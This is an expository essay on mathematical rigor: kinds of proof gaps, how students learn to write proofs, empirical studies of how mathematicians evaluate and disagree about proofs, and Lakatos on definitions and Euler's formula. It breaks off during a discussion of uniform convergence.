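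Aberdein and Ashton survey attempts to analyze proofs using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme for arguments in general. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda (the data), so he is presumably British (the claim), since people born in Bermuda generally are (the warrant), under various statutes (the backing). The research paper gives the data, that G has order p, and the claim, that G is cyclic. The reader supplies the warrant, which is the theorem, and looks up its proof, the backing, only if she doubts it. The textbook includes that proof but omits most of the reasons for its smaller steps.

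The logician Erik Krabbe distinguishes several occasions for a proof: thinking one up to convince oneself, working on one with others, presenting it to them, publishing it and teaching it. Notes that convinced their author may not suit a journal or a classroom.

### Kinds of gap

The gaps in the two shorter versions are harmless. In 2003 the philosopher Don Fallis classified gaps by what the author had in mind and what he had checked. Hamami quotes and reworks three of Fallis's definitions in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, a paper that predates his defense of the standard view.

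An author leaves an inferential gap when the sequence of propositions he has in mind is not a proof. Suppose he claims that every group of order p² is cyclic. He argues that the order of the subgroup formed by the powers of g divides p² and is not 1, so it must be p². He has forgotten that the order could also be p. The light switches, a group of order 2², are a counterexample to his claim.

An author leaves an enthymematic gap when he doesn't state all of the proof he has in mind. (An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise.) The textbook author does this when he writes, without proof, that the powers of g form a subgroup. Fallis thought authors do this largely to communicate better, because the new parts of a proof stand out more when the familiar parts are left out.

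An author leaves an untraversed gap when he has not tried to verify directly that each proposition in the proof he has in mind follows from earlier ones by a basic inference. For example, he might work through three of a proof's twelve cases, see how the rest should go, and write "the other cases are similar". If nobody else has worked through the remaining nine, the gap is universally untraversed.

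A gap can be of more than one kind. If the ninth case fails, the author's untraversed gap was also an inferential gap. A reader can't always tell the kinds apart, because "the other cases are similar" reads the same whether the author checked three cases or all twelve. She can see that something is missing, but she has to do the nine cases herself to find out whether it matters. Once she has, the gap is no longer universally untraversed, even if she never tells anyone.

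Hamami treats an inference as an operation that turns good grounds for the premises into good grounds for the conclusion, and he explains each of the three kinds of gap he discusses as a different failure. In an inferential gap, the proof's author misjudges the result of the operation. In an untraversed gap, the author never carries it out. In an enthymematic gap, the author carries it out successfully and fails only in what they tell the reader, so this kind is the least worrying.

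### Which gaps experts accept

Nobody leaves an inferential gap on purpose, but authors often leave the other kinds intentionally. A philosopher interviewed eight mathematicians about how they referee papers to find out what intentional gaps in published proofs are like. The interviews supported the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's 2009 suggestion that the acceptable enthymematic gaps are those that the relevant experts can see while still finding the proof convincing.

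By this rule an author can also give too much detail, and a referee may well ask for less in the straightforward parts of a proof. The interviewer also concluded that refereeing limits how many intentional gaps of certain kinds get into print. That is plausible for gaps where nobody has worked out the missing step, since a gap is no longer of this kind once a referee works the step out. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because they cover only eight people describing their own habits.

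Easwaran's rule fits the prime-order theorem well. An algebraist sees everything missing from "since G has order p, it is cyclic" and isn't troubled by it. The omissions would trouble a student in her first algebra course, but the research paper isn't written for her. The textbook is, so there "the relevant experts" has to mean something like "students who have read the earlier chapters".

An example of Hamami's is a harder case for Easwaran's rule. The prime number theorem gives the approximate number of primes below any large number, and in 2007 Jeremy Avigad and colleagues published a computer-checked formal proof of it. If an author wrote down the axioms and then "hence the prime number theorem", number theorists would all see the gap and still be convinced that the theorem is true, but none of them would call this a proof. They are convinced because they have seen proofs elsewhere. Easwaran's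 rule therefore has to require that experts find the particular argument convincing, as well as its conclusion.

Hamami used the example for a different purpose, to show that gaps are hard to define in terms of formal proof. If a step has a gap whenever the author has not written out a formal derivation of it, almost every ordinary proof is full of gaps. If it has a gap only when no such derivation can exist, the one-line proof of the prime number theorem has none. A compromise is to ask whether someone could routinely supply the derivation, but when Hamami wrote this paper he did not yet think "routinely" had a clear meaning.

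He also states the conditions for an enthymematic gap more exactly. The author must know a chain of accepted inferences that fills the gap and must have verified it. Other people in the field must be able to rebuild that chain easily from common background knowledge. The one-line proof fails this test because nobody can easily rebuild a proof of the prime number theorem. The author who wrote "the other cases are similar" after checking three also fails, because he has not verified the rest. Under Easwaran's rule, his proof would be acceptable if it convinced the experts, and they cannot tell from the text how many cases he checked.

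"Easily" and "common" still leave a lot to judgment. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes how reviewers assessed solutions to a mathematical problem. One solution included a calculation of homology (roughly, a description of the holes in a shape). There are many frameworks for such calculations, and the only clue to which one it used was the word "cellular", which appeared once, at the end. Some reviewers thought the solution came closest to how mathematicians want results written, and the editorial decision was "Essentially Flawless". But not naming the framework made the solution difficult to verify. Although the gap was acceptable by Easwaran's rule, one more sentence at the start would have improved the proof.

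The relevant experts may also check a proof in different ways, depending on what they already know and what they prefer, as the philosopher Line Edslev Andersen and her co-authors suggest. If so, one expert may fill a gap at a glance and another may get stuck. Andersen and her co-authors see this as a reason to have several experts check a result before relying on it. Ashton avoids the question of which experts count by basing rigor on what would convince an imagined "universal audience". An author still has to guess what such an audience would accept, presumably by thinking of actual readers.

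Experts at different times disagree too. Euclid's readers accepted inferences from diagrams that most mathematicians now regard as gaps. Hamami calls these rigorization gaps and adds them to Fallis's list, because they need not involve any mistake, omission or unchecked step by the standards of Euclid's time. Easwaran's rule can help an author predict which omissions her readers will accept, but their acceptance doesn't guarantee that the argument is sound.

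### A draft with too much in it

A new doctoral student has to learn what counts as common background knowledge in a field. Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen (2021), in *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians*, studied how one student, whom they call Adam, did this with the help of his supervisor, whom they call Thomas. Adam was talented, knew the subject of his paper very well and was good at presenting mathematics, but he had no experience writing research papers for mathematicians. His first draft was very detailed, and he and Thomas revised it over two years.

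Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen compared the drafts and interviewed both men about why they had made the changes. One main purpose of the changes was to suit the paper's readers. The logic student in the recorded supervision meeting had a sketch that his supervisor found too thin, whereas Adam started with a very full draft, but both had to learn how much detail a particular reader needs. Adam's case isolates this skill better because he knew the mathematics and could explain it, while the logic student's theorem may have been false.

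According to Andersen and colleagues, some of the changes to Adam's draft drew the reader into a mathematical narrative, and the others prepared the proofs for her to validate. A narrative needs more than correct steps. If a reader of the prime-order proof knows from the start that the aim is to rule out every size of subgroup except the smallest and the largest, she has a reason to be interested when Lagrange's theorem comes up. A reader of the table has had no reason to expect line 11 when she reaches it.

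The proofs in the finished paper were written to allow two types of validation, and Andersen and colleagues found that a reader could easily switch between them. Readers need to switch because they doubt some parts of a proof more than others. Someone reading the textbook proof might accept the use of Lagrange's theorem at once, then stop to check that the powers of g form a subgroup. She would have to read the whole table at the same slow pace, while the half-sentence from the research paper would give her nothing to examine if she wanted to slow down.

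This was one paper by one pair of authors, and other supervisors may work differently. But the paper took two years of revision even though the student already knew his material, which suggests that knowing a subject teaches a student rather little about writing for others who know it.

A mathematics professor whom Lee (2019) interviewed for *Mathematical discourse in PhD theses* had also learned to write mathematics from his supervisor, without formal teaching. He watched how his supervisor wrote and had his own writing corrected, which he called "a form of apprenticeship". Another professor told Lee that authors should understand the theory down to its most trivial details before they begin a paper. This agrees with Hamami's condition that an author must have verified the steps she leaves out.

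### Conventions of wording

A proof with the right amount of detail can still put readers off if its steps are worded oddly. Many conventions of wording are unwritten, and one way to find them is to break them and see who objects. Lew and Mejía-Ramos (2019) did this in *Linguistic Conventions of Mathematical Proof Writing at the Undergraduate Level* by giving mathematicians and undergraduates seven partial proofs and asking them to point out any unusual language.

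Blum-Smith (2020) discusses one of the results in *The things in proofs are weird*. Eight mathematicians read sample proofs from students' exams, as did fifteen undergraduates who had all taken at least one course involving proofs. One proof began "Let ∀n ∈ ℤ", which reads "let for all integers n". Seven of the mathematicians objected to this without prompting, and the eighth did when asked about it. Only four of the undergraduates noticed it unprompted, and six saw nothing unconventional in it even when the interviewer asked them directly.

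The conventional opening is "Let n be an integer". "Let" introduces and names one object, while "for all" only begins a statement about every integer. Blum-Smith suspects that students get this wrong because the objects in proofs are so strange. In the prime-order proof, g is a single but unspecified element of G, and G is a single group that could be any group of prime order. The author has to treat g as one definite thing while using nothing about it except that it isn't the identity. People seldom have to think this way outside mathematics.

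Blum-Smith distinguishes abilities that students bring to mathematics, such as the ability to reason, from enculturated ones, which they usually develop only through contact with mathematicians. He counts handling these objects as enculturated, along with the reasoning behind the phrase "without loss of generality". Teachers find such abilities hard to teach because they no longer notice using them. Blum-Smith fully noticed the first of these abilities only fairly recently, after about twenty years in mathematics education. It is therefore tacit knowledge that experts could write down if they realized they were relying on it. His explanation is still a hypothesis, and he would like to know what the six students thought the sentence meant.

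The mathematicians in the study also expected proofs to follow the ordinary conventions of academic writing, which some of the students didn't know applied to proofs. They judged how formal a proof should be by its context. Lew and Mejía Ramos (2020) followed this up in *Linguistic conventions of mathematical proof writing across pedagogical contexts* by surveying mathematicians on whether certain phrases would be unconventional in an undergraduate textbook, on a lecturer's blackboard and in a student's work.

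The respondents objected to some of the phrases in all three settings. They held textbook authors to stricter norms than lecturers or students, and in some cases they judged blackboard proofs differently from student work. They also did not consider certain phrases unconventional, though earlier literature had suggested they were. A student who imitates blackboard proofs may therefore pick up habits that her marker dislikes, and one who follows published advice may avoid phrases that nobody objects to. Lew and Mejía Ramos argue that these varied expectations could make it hard for students to become good at writing proofs.

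Mathematicians' judgments of a proof depend partly on things outside the proof. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians evaluations of proof* identifies three that affect how they evaluate students' work: the goals of the course, the instructor's expectations and the type of assessment.

Doctoral theses are closer to research papers. Lee examined eight mathematics theses from the National University of Singapore and counted the expressions that guided readers, addressed them or showed the writer's attitude to the content. Almost a third were transitions such as "hence" and "therefore". Nearly as many involved the reader directly, often through instructions such as "let", "suppose", "recall" and "note that". Expressions that involved the reader were the second most common type in the mathematics theses, but only the sixth or seventh in comparable figures for applied linguistics, electronic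 engineering and computer science.

Lee infers that the author treats the reader as a fellow mathematician who is partly responsible for constructing the argument. An author who writes "Recall the definition" also assumes that the reader has already learned it. Expressions of caution made up less than 1 percent in mathematics, though they are among the three most common categories in the other subjects. Expressions of certainty such as "clearly" and "one can easily see that", which often mark a gap, also made up less than 1 percent. Unless these theses had very few gaps, their authors left most of them without any such signal. Lee chose theses that showed typical mathematical reasoning and did all the coding, although another specialist verified it, so the exact percentages matter less than the large differences.

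Another solution in *First Proof Second Batch* broke conventions like these. It used notation that most mathematicians would consider incorrect, and one reviewer called a clause stating that something "structurally mandates" an inequality "especially egregious". The solution was also divided into parts, where separate lemmas would have been clearer. The editorial decision was minor revisions. A lemma is a smaller result with its own statement and proof, so a reader can check it once and then remember only the statement. Dividing a proof into lemmas can therefore make it easier to follow without adding or removing any steps.

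## How mathematicians decide that an argument is convincing, and how far they agree

A student who learns from a supervisor's objections or a marker's comments assumes that other mathematicians would object to the same things. Education researchers have tested this assumption by giving mathematicians arguments to judge and comparing their verdicts. Some also recorded how the mathematicians reached those verdicts, which makes the disagreements easier to understand.

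### How an expert checks a proof

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight mathematicians, one at a time, to think aloud while they judged up to eight arguments in number theory. All eight did research and had refereed for journals, but none worked in number theory. Weber presented four arguments as students' attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. The other four were at the level of an advanced undergraduate course, and he presented them as submissions to an expository journal.

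Before checking any single line, seven of the eight readers worked out what kind of proof they were reading, mainly by looking at what the author assumed. One reader noticed that an argument began with an odd n² and checked that the even case came later. Another saw that the second line of an argument set n equal to 3m, which assumes the conclusion, and immediately rejected the argument. Strictly speaking, that was hasty, since an author may assume anything that the final reasoning doesn't depend on, but none of the readers made that allowance.

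Then they went line by line. On 225 occasions a reader came to an assertion they could judge. The readers accepted the assertion without comment on 122 of these occasions (54 percent), rejected it on 20 and could not decide on 6. On the remaining 77, they doubted the assertion at first and then convinced themselves it was right, and Weber analyzed how they did so.

In 15 of the 77 cases, the reader worked out a short proof. One reader checked the claim that a number that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 cannot be a perfect square. Such a number is odd, so the reader squared the odd number 2k + 1, got 4(k² + k) + 1, and saw that the remainder is always 1. In another 33 cases, the reader gave a reason that fell short of a proof. One reader accepted that if a product leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, then one factor must leave 1 and the other 3. He asked how else two numbers could multiply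 to give 3, but didn't list the possible products.

In 19 cases, a quarter of the 77, readers relied on examples. Faced with the same claim about perfect squares, another reader worked out that 5², 6², 7² and 8² leave remainders 1, 0, 1 and 0, tried 24² as well, and was satisfied. Someone else had to judge whether 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even a. He checked that 3² + 1 is 10 and moved on. (He was right, because 3ᵃ is then a power of 9, and every power of 9 leaves remainder 1.)

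In 7 of the 19 cases, the example showed the reader why the claim holds in general. One reader, puzzled by a formula for the sum of a number's divisors, tried it on 8. The reader paired 1 with 8 and 2 with 4, and noticed that each pair has one number below the square root of 8 and one above it. The same pairing works for any number that isn't a perfect square. The remaining ten explanations fitted no category.

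Hamami's defense of the standard view depends on readers breaking each step into inferences that they have already certified. The 15 short proofs fit this description, and most of the 33 informal reasons could probably be made to fit, but the 12 cases in which readers relied on examples without seeing a general reason do not. However, the readers were outsiders with limited time, and they may be stricter when they referee. A topologist among them also remarked that examples are easier to use in number theory than in his own field.

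The mathematicians were also willing to leave a question open. Four of the eight could not decide whether one step was valid in a proof published in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, although one of the four called the proof "probably valid".

Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine research mathematicians about reading published proofs. Besides reading line by line, the mathematicians may read a proof in larger modules or rely on other mathematicians having read it. Weber, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2014), in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a statement from examples or authority, and sometimes are not fully convinced by a proof they have read. Whether a student finds an argument convincing is therefore a separate question from whether it is a proof.

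### What a famous name adds

In 1983, Gila Hanna claimed that an author's reputation counts for more than rigorous proof in getting a theorem accepted. Other educators thought that mathematicians pay no attention to authority, and that students should learn not to either. Nobody had tested this on mathematicians until 2009, when Inglis and Mejía-Ramos reported three experiments in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*.

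In the first study, 190 research mathematicians in Australia and Britain and 194 British undergraduates read three arguments on a website and rated how persuasive they found each one, using a slider from 0 to 100 percent. The website showed the author's name to about half of the readers, chosen at random. One argument was a heuristic about the digits of π, by the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers. Another was a picture that J. E. Littlewood had offered in support of a fixed-point theorem, which concerns points that a function maps to themselves. The third was an ordinary proof by induction about the size of the nth prime, from an undergraduate textbook.

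Gowers's name raised the ratings of his heuristic by 8 points on average. Littlewood's name raised the researchers' ratings of his picture by 17 points but had no significant effect on the students' ratings. Many students wrote that a picture is not a proof, and one called proving things with a graph "a cardinal sin, as I have been taught". Naming the textbook made no difference to the ratings of the induction proof, which were around 80 percent in both groups.

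Because the induction proof came from a textbook rather than a famous mathematician, the second experiment replaced it with a harder one by George Pólya. The 71 American researchers who took part found it highly persuasive, and equally so with or without his name. The third experiment asked 214 researchers how far the argument alone persuaded them that the claim was true. Gowers's and Littlewood's names still raised the ratings.

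Inglis and Mejía-Ramos suggest that an author's name can only reduce the uncertainty readers still have after reading an argument. Readers of a heuristic or a picture are still unsure at the end, so it helps them to know that Gowers or Littlewood thought it worth printing. Readers of a short, complete proof don't need to know this. Alternatively, mathematicians might ignore the author of anything that looks like a formal proof, however uncertain they are. Distinguishing these explanations would require a proof too long for readers to check fully. When Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture was being examined, one mathematician said that it "must be right", partly because Perelman's earlier work had been reliable. That is only one remark, but it favors the first explanation.

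Ratings of persuasiveness are also hard to interpret because people can understand the question differently. One researcher gave Gowers's heuristic 0 percent and asked whether anybody thought it would persuade a research mathematician. Another gave it 100 percent because it completely persuaded him that the conjecture was reasonable. They may have disagreed only about what the slider meant. In *How persuaded are you?*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2008) had already identified at least five ways to understand such a question. Presentation also affects ratings. In *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, the same two researchers found that mathematicians rate a picture as significantly more persuasive when text describes it.

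### Disagreement over a calculus argument

A yes-or-no question about validity leaves less room for interpretation. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether one purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to call it valid. Those who called it invalid were more confident in their verdict than those who called it valid. Most of those who had accepted the argument did not change their verdict after the researchers showed them a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

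It may seem odd that professionals could disagree about first-year material. A different calculus argument illustrates how it can happen. Suppose an author wants to show that eˣ is its own derivative. He writes

eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …

and differentiates each term, which gives 0 + 1 + x + x²/2 + …, the same series again. One reader accepts this. Another points out that the rule "differentiate each term" holds for finite sums but can fail for infinite ones. The series sin x + (sin 2x)/4 + (sin 3x)/9 + … has a finite sum for every x, yet differentiating its terms at x = 0 gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The step is safe for eˣ because a theorem allows it for power series. Both readers may know this theorem perfectly well and still disagree about whether the author may use it silently.

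A dispute of this kind would explain why the people who accepted the calculus argument were so reluctant to change their minds. If they had overlooked the gap, many should have changed their minds when they saw it, but if they had already judged it harmless, hearing about it again would give them no new reason to object. This isn't conclusive, because people also dislike taking back an answer. The difference in confidence makes sense too, since a reader who rejects an argument can point to a particular line, while one who accepts it can only say that she found nothing serious. Perhaps applied mathematicians responded as they did because they mostly work with functions for which such steps succeed.

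Weber had seen the same thing with a student argument that went straight from n·n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. All eight mathematicians could supply the missing theorem, that a prime which divides a product divides one of the factors, but they all struggled to reach a verdict because they didn't know which theorems the student's class had covered. Five rejected the argument, each with some reservation. One of the other three accepted it but wished the student had mentioned that 3 is prime. The other student arguments received only one dissenting verdict, from a mathematician who disliked the awkward opening lines of the correct proof.

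### Typical and untypical proofs

Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. Weber and Czocher (2019) reached a milder conclusion in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, after asking 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98 percent of the mathematicians agreed about the three arguments that used standard methods of inference, while 62 percent accepted a computer-assisted argument and 39 percent accepted a visual one.

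People on both sides of these divisions regarded the two arguments as unusual. They knew that many colleagues might not share their verdict, and they thought it depended on context. People who believe they have found an error don't usually describe their verdict this way.

In a set of slides, Weber (2015), in *Proof as Cluster Concept*, offers a theory that fits this pattern. He compares "proof" to the word "mother". A typical mother gave birth to the child, is its genetic parent and takes care of it. When these come apart, people use compounds such as "birth mother", "adoptive mother" and "stepmother", and asking which of the women is really the mother gets them nowhere. Weber thinks a typical proof likewise has several properties at once:

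- It is convincing.
- A human mathematician can survey and understand it.
- It reasons deductively from known facts, independently of experience.
- A reader can fill in every gap.
- It uses a system of representation with social norms about which inferences are acceptable.
- Mathematicians have accepted it as valid through a formal review.

A computer-assisted argument may be convincing even though nobody can survey the calculation. A picture may be easy to survey, but mathematicians have no settled norms for what one may infer from it. People who give different weights to how convincing an argument is, how easy it is to survey and whether it follows settled norms will therefore classify these arguments differently, even when they agree about what each one achieves. However, Davies and colleagues found that mathematicians broadly agree on how people should describe what mathematicians mean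 by "proof".

The results of 2013 and 2019 are compatible if an argument can be elementary without being typical. A calculus argument uses familiar objects and no computer, but it is untypical if it leaves a gap that some mathematicians consider too large. The three arguments on which Weber and Czocher found agreement presumably had no such gap. This explanation risks circularity, because one could call any proof "untypical" as soon as people disagree about it. Weber and Czocher partly avoid this by describing the agreed cases independently, through their methods of inference. But three arguments that drew agreement and one that didn't are too few to show how often mathematicians disagree about ordinary proofs.

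Purpose and audience also affect how mathematicians judge a proof. According to *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, the mathematicians in Weber and Czocher's study were less tolerant of a gap in a proof meant to establish a new result than in one meant for recreation, in an expository journal. They also considered whether the intended reader could fill the gap. When a question doesn't specify the purpose and the reader, each respondent has to imagine them, which may explain some of the measured disagreement.

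Mathematicians share most of the standards a doctoral student has to learn. Nearly all of them will reject an argument that proves the converse of a claim instead of the claim itself, and nearly all will accept a correct proof by contradiction. They agree less about which familiar theorems she may use without naming them, and her supervisor's opinion on this partly reflects local custom.

### The same proof from a colleague and from a student

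In *The role of authorial context*, Davies, Miller and Infante deliberately changed the context. They took three propositions from an introductory course on proof and prepared a complete and an incomplete version of a proof for each. One proposition is that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers with no prime among them. One such run is 101! + 2, 101! + 3 and so on up to 101! + 101, where 101! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 101. The first number is divisible by 2 because both 101! and 2 are, the second is divisible by 3 for the same reason, and so on up to the last, which is divisible by 101.

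Nine mathematicians at one American university first read the incomplete versions as proofs that a colleague had presented in a lecture, and generally thought them good. One said she had read assuming the text would be correct. Five explicitly excused the gaps, and one of these said that leaving out a step was good because it makes students think. The interviewers then told them that a student had written the same text. Most of the mathematicians became more critical of it, although they could follow the argument as easily as before.

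This result is consistent with the experiments with Pólya's proof, in which the name made no difference, because Pólya's proof was complete and these proofs had gaps. When a colleague skips a step, the reader assumes he could fill it in, but a beginner who skips the same step may not have seen that anything was missing. Fallis's kinds of gap differ in this way, and the readers were using the author's identity to guess which kind they were looking at.

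Like Moore's professors, these readers were also judging how much the student understood, which a valid proof may not show. One of the nine would have accepted an incomplete proof from a real analysis student, but was less convinced by it from a student in the introductory course. The change in attitude is therefore probably due in part to readers judging the student's understanding as well as the proof's validity.

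The study's design makes it hard to say how much. All the mathematicians saw the colleague's version before the student's, so they may have become more critical because the interviewer had asked them again. For the student's version they also had to give a score out of ten, which encourages people to look for faults, and for two of the three propositions they saw the complete proof beside the incomplete one. The comparison would be more reliable if half of the mathematicians had started with the student's version.

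### Beauty and explanation

Mathematicians want more from a proof than validity. On MathOverflow, a website where researchers answer one another's questions, they wrote "nice proof" 92 times between 2009 and 2013, and "valid proof" only 20 times. Inglis and Aberdein (2014) counted these phrases in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, where they studied whether mathematicians agree about such qualities.

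They asked 112 mathematicians, 47 of them doctoral students, to read one proof and say how well each of twenty adjectives described it. The theorem concerns a finite set of points in the plane that do not all lie on one line. It states that some line contains exactly two of them. The proof goes roughly like this:

> Pair every line through at least two of the points with each point not on that line. Choose a pair, a point P and a line L, with the smallest distance between them. Suppose L contains three of the points. Then two of them lie on the same side of the spot on L nearest to P (one may lie on the spot itself). Draw the line through P and the farther of the two. The nearer one is closer to this new line than P is to L, which contradicts the choice of P and L. So L contains exactly two.

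This proof is "simply the best", according to the book it comes from. Of the 112 mathematicians, 51 (46 percent) more or less agreed, rating it high for beauty, precision and usefulness and low for intricacy. Another 25 (22 percent) found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise. The other 36 (32 percent) rated it low on everything. Hanna and Larvor add that this division did not correlate significantly with research area or career stage, so one can't attribute it to doctoral students who had yet to acquire the right taste.

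Judgments of explanatory value came out very differently. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues used nine proofs of one proposition, that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x = 1 or x = 4. They showed 38 mathematicians from Auckland and Rutgers two of the proofs at a time and asked which better explained why the proposition holds. Each mathematician made twenty choices, for a total of 760.

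From these choices they calculated a score b for each proof, using a model in which proof i beats proof j with probability

e^(bᵢ) / (e^(bᵢ) + e^(bⱼ)).

Only the differences between scores mean anything. With a difference of 0, each proof wins half the time.

| Proof | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | rearranges and factorizes, in prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | asserts the factorization | 1.23 |
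| Substitution | replaces x by y + 1 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | shows that no other x satisfies the equation | 0.56 |
| Two-column | the elementary proof with more steps written out | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | expands the polynomial as a Taylor series | −0.25 |
| Visual | cuts up and reshapes a cube | −1.97 |
| Experimental | finds approximate solutions by computer | −2.70 |

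To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly split the mathematicians into two random halves, calculated the scores for each half, and correlated the two sets. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the average was 0.947. Pure and applied mathematicians produced nearly the same scores.

The elementary and two-column proofs contain the same argument, yet by the formula the elementary one would win about 85 percent of direct comparisons. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the two-column proof's additional detail hinders readers who don't need it. The mathematicians were told to ignore how a proof might strike a particular audience, but it seems they couldn't or didn't want to.

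These two studies differed in both question and method. Inglis and Aberdein did not include "explanatory" among their twenty adjectives. They also asked for absolute ratings of one proof, whereas people judge much more consistently when they compare. Two mathematicians who disagree about whether a proof is beautiful might still rank ten proofs in the same order, and Mejía Ramos and colleagues propose testing this.

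The figure of 0.947 may overstate how far individual mathematicians agree, because it compares group averages, which can match closely even when individuals differ. The nine proofs also varied enormously in quality, which made it easier to agree on their order. One was a numerical experiment that doesn't prove anything. The researchers note that the proofs were extremely simple, and that agreement might be lower for proofs in specialized topics, where mathematicians' own understanding varies more.

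### From test arguments to research papers

Nearly all of these experiments used material that an undergraduate could follow, partly because researchers can't expect a hundred volunteers to spend a week on a paper outside their field. Simple material also makes disagreement easier to interpret. When 109 mathematicians disagree about calculus, the reason is unlikely to be that some of them don't know calculus, so the remaining explanation is that they differ in what they will let an author leave out. That difference doesn't disappear in research papers, which omit far more. But specialists who have read the same papers may have developed common habits, so we can't conclude that they disagree more often.

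The agreement found for typical arguments is harder to carry over. More than 98 percent of mathematicians can recognize a standard proof when they can check all of it. In a research paper, readers have to trust some steps or spend days on them. Even in a proof written for undergraduates and their teachers, half of Weber's readers could not tell whether a step was valid. If Inglis and Mejía-Ramos are right about uncertainty, an author's name could also begin to matter when readers are unsure of a step.

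Volunteers in an experiment also judge a fixed text, usually alone and within minutes. In the recorded meeting, the logic student's supervisor could ask questions and tell him to write the argument out in detail. Experiments on first verdicts can't show how much disagreement would remain after the author added such detail. For the proof about eˣ, one sentence naming the theorem on power series would probably satisfy both readers.

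## What makes a definition good

A badly chosen definition does more damage than a gap in a proof, because every theorem about the defined object depends on the definition, while one more sentence can often repair the gap. Coumans and Consoli (2023), in *Definitions in practice*, quote a mathematician who would tolerate "a bit of hand waving" in a proof but not in a definition.

A definition can't be false. *Definitions in Mathematics* (Alm, 2026) gives the example of calling a positive integer semiprime if it is the product of exactly two primes, which may be equal. Then 4, 6 and 9 are semiprime because mathematicians have declared that they are, and nobody can refute a declaration. Logically, the word only abbreviates the longer phrase, and mathematicians could write out the phrase each time and still prove the same theorems.

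An author could call a number "blue" if it is a semiprime below 50 or a multiple of 17. This definition is clear and consistent, but it is bad because nobody has a reason to study blue numbers. Tappenden observes in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* that mathematicians often aim to find the "proper" definition in their research, and count finding it as a significant advance in knowledge. It is harder to say what new knowledge they gain.

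### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

The philosopher Imre Lakatos answered this in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), an imaginary lesson in which a teacher and his students discuss Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For now, a polyhedron means any solid with flat faces and straight edges.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
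|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hole inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame, beveled front and back | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a smaller cube on top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

Three of the four solids violate the formula, although the teacher has a proof of it:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. There is now one face fewer, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1.
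2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and splits one face into two, so the total doesn't change.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time, working inwards from the outside. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a vertex and a face. The total still doesn't change.
4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The students could reply that a cube with a hole inside was never a real polyhedron, and reword the definition to exclude it. Lakatos called this monster-barring. They could also admit that it is a polyhedron and restrict the theorem to a class that looks safe, such as convex solids. He called this exception-barring. Or they could reinterpret the terms, for example by counting the hollow cube as two cubes, each with a total of 2.

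Lakatos objected to all these replies because people can make them without looking at the proof. If the students exclude solids with cavities or tunnels, they rule out the hollow cube and the frame, but the cube with a smaller cube on top has neither and still gives 3. If they restrict the formula to convex solids, they lose cases for which it holds. An L-shaped block isn't convex, but it satisfies the formula, since 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

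Lakatos preferred to ask which step of the proof a counterexample breaks. Step 1 cuts out one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat. The picture frame fails this step because its surface would tear, and the hollow cube fails because its inner surface is left over as a separate piece. The step therefore relied on a hidden lemma, an assumption that the author never stated. The cube with a smaller cube on top passes step 1 but fails at step 2. One of its faces is a square ring around the base of the smaller cube, and the first line drawn from the ring's outer edge to its inner edge doesn't split the ring in two.

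The students can now build both assumptions into the definition. The theorem is then about polyhedra that one can flatten after removing a face, and in which every diagonal of a face splits that face in two. Lakatos called this kind of definition proof-generated. The students have learned which properties the proof uses, and the original definition did not include them.

If the picture frame's front and back are flat instead of beveled, each is a single ring-shaped face, and the count is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The flat frame satisfies the formula even though it violates both conditions, because the two violations cancel out in the count. So the new definition's conditions are necessary for this proof but not for the formula. A student who tested the formula only by counting would have taken the flat frame as support for it.

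### Uniform convergence

Another of Lakatos's examples comes from calculus. Continuous functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … can converge to a function f that is not continuous, though it seems that f should be. For example, let fₙ(x) = xⁿ for x from 0 to 1. As n grows, xⁿ approaches 0 for every x below 1 but stays at 1 when x = 1, so the limit has a jump there.

To prove that f is continuous at a point a, one would compare f(x) with f(a) by way of some fₙ:

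|f(x) − f(a)| ≤ |f(x) − fₙ(x)| + |fₙ(x) − fₙ(a)| + |fₙ(a) − f(a)|.

The middle term is small for x near a, because fₙ is continuous. The outer terms are small only if a single n brings fₙ close to f at a and at all the nearby points x. Ordinary, or pointwise, convergence doesn't guarantee such an n, because it lets n depend on x. For example, xⁿ first falls below 1/2 at n = 7 when x = 0.9, at n = 69 when x = 0.99, and at n = 693 when x = 0.999, and no single n works for every x below 1.

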